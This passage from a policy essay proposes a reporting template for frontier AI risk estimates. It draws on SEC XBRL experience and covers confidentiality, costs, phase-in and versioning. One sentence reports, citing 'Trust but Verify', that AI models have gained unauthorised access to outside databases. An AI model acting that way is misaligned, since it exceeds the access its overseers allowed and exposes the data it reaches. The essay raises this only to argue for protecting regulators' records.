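Both objections apply to some fields much more than others. It is hard to see how an attacker gains from learning that an estimate covers twelve months, or that it lies between 0.1% and 1%. A template could publish a coarse version of most fields and give the regulator the full one:

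| Field | Public version | Regulator's version |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier | The full configuration behind it |
| Estimate | A range, rounded to powers of ten | The central estimate and exact range |
| Safeguards assumed | "All", "some" or "none" | A list, with known failure rates |
| Evidence | Names and dates of tests | Results by topic, with the model's answers |
| Route to the harm | A general description | Every step and its probability |

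The law already protects much of what developers file from public disclosure. *SB 53* exempts reports to the state from California's public records law. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to keep the contents of the Model Documentation Form confidential. From 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

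Companies can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing results, so their claims need to be tested. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission can make a company justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe each redaction without revealing its content. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A template could apply the same rule to each field.

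Sending everything to the regulator would be dangerous because one database would hold the weak points of every frontier model. *Trust but Verify* notes that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. For the most dangerous material, the record could hold only a reference and a hash of the file, and officials could read the file itself at the company. Inspections would take longer, but a thief who copied the database would not get instructions for an attack.

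### What tagging cost listed companies

The SEC has cited two surveys of XBRL costs, with different results. In 2018 the American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' body that helped to create XBRL, looked at what 1,032 small listed companies paid outside firms to prepare and file their tagged data. The median was $2,500 a year, down 69% since 2014, and the average was $5,850. The Nasdaq stock exchange surveyed 151 of its listed companies at about the same time and found a median of $7,500 a quarter, or $30,000 a year.

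The twelvefold gap is probably because the surveys covered different companies and costs. The first survey covered only companies worth up to $75 million and counted only the fees they paid to others, while Nasdaq's companies were often larger and may have counted their own staff's time. Each organisation also had a side in the debate over reporting burdens. Even Nasdaq's median is small for a company with hundreds of millions in revenue, though it could matter to a very small one.

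Thousands of companies share the cost of XBRL software, so a small company can buy the service cheaply. Far fewer frontier developers would share the cost of software for AI risk records. If it cost $2 million to build, five developers would pay $400,000 each, whereas 5,000 companies would pay $400 each. But $400,000 is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company above California's threshold. The regulator could also write the software and give it away, as XBRL US did with its validation rules.

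Producing the numbers would take more work than formatting them. If six experts spend a week on each of six harms, one model takes 36 person-weeks, and four models a year take about three people working full time. Companies that follow the EU code already have to estimate these risks, so much of that work isn't new. The added work would be re-estimating the risks of older models and answering reference cases, and it would fall on safety researchers who could otherwise be testing models. Separate forms for the EU, California, New York and Illinois would take up more of their time without improving safety.

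### Starting small, and changing the form later

The SEC phased in XBRL over three years, starting with the largest companies in 2009, then other large ones in 2010 and the rest in 2011. In its first year, a company tagged each note to its accounts as one block of text, and only later tagged the figures inside it. For the first two years, a company had limited legal liability for errors in the tagged file if it made an honest attempt and corrected them promptly.

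An AI regulator could phase in the template's fields. It would gain little by starting with the largest companies, because there are only about five in total. In the first year, developers might have to identify the model, harm, period and safeguards, but could give their estimate in words. In the second year, after a trial with reference cases, the regulator could require numerical ranges. It could require the detailed steps behind each estimate later.

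A developer that fears a lawsuit over every honest estimate will choose "no estimate possible" whenever it can, so early protection from liability should cover good-faith estimates that turn out to be wrong. It should not cover invented figures, concealed test results or the harm itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, is what would give a developer's other obligations consequences.

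The main argument against any mandate now is that the methods are immature. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late leaves society exposed. Freedman warns against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place". The Carnegie report argues that California's initial choices will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

A partial answer is to issue the template in versions. The law would only give the regulator the power to prescribe a form, and the regulator would publish a new edition every year, as accountants do with their taxonomy. The form could also define what an estimate refers to but let developers choose how to make it. A field for the time period, for example, will not become obsolete when someone invents a better test. Waiting also has a drawback, because each company is meanwhile building its own reporting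 system around its own definitions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents structured transparency as a way to gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology.

Version numbers do not make anybody revise the form, however, and an AI Office that reviews its code every two years could fall several generations of models behind. If each edition of the form expired after eighteen months, the regulator would have to publish a new one or lose the mandate.

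Some fields would still influence what developers do. If the template required a score on a named virology test, companies would keep running that test after it had become too easy for every model, and might put off building a harder one. The names of tests should therefore go in a code list that the regulator can change at short notice, and developers should be able to propose replacements.
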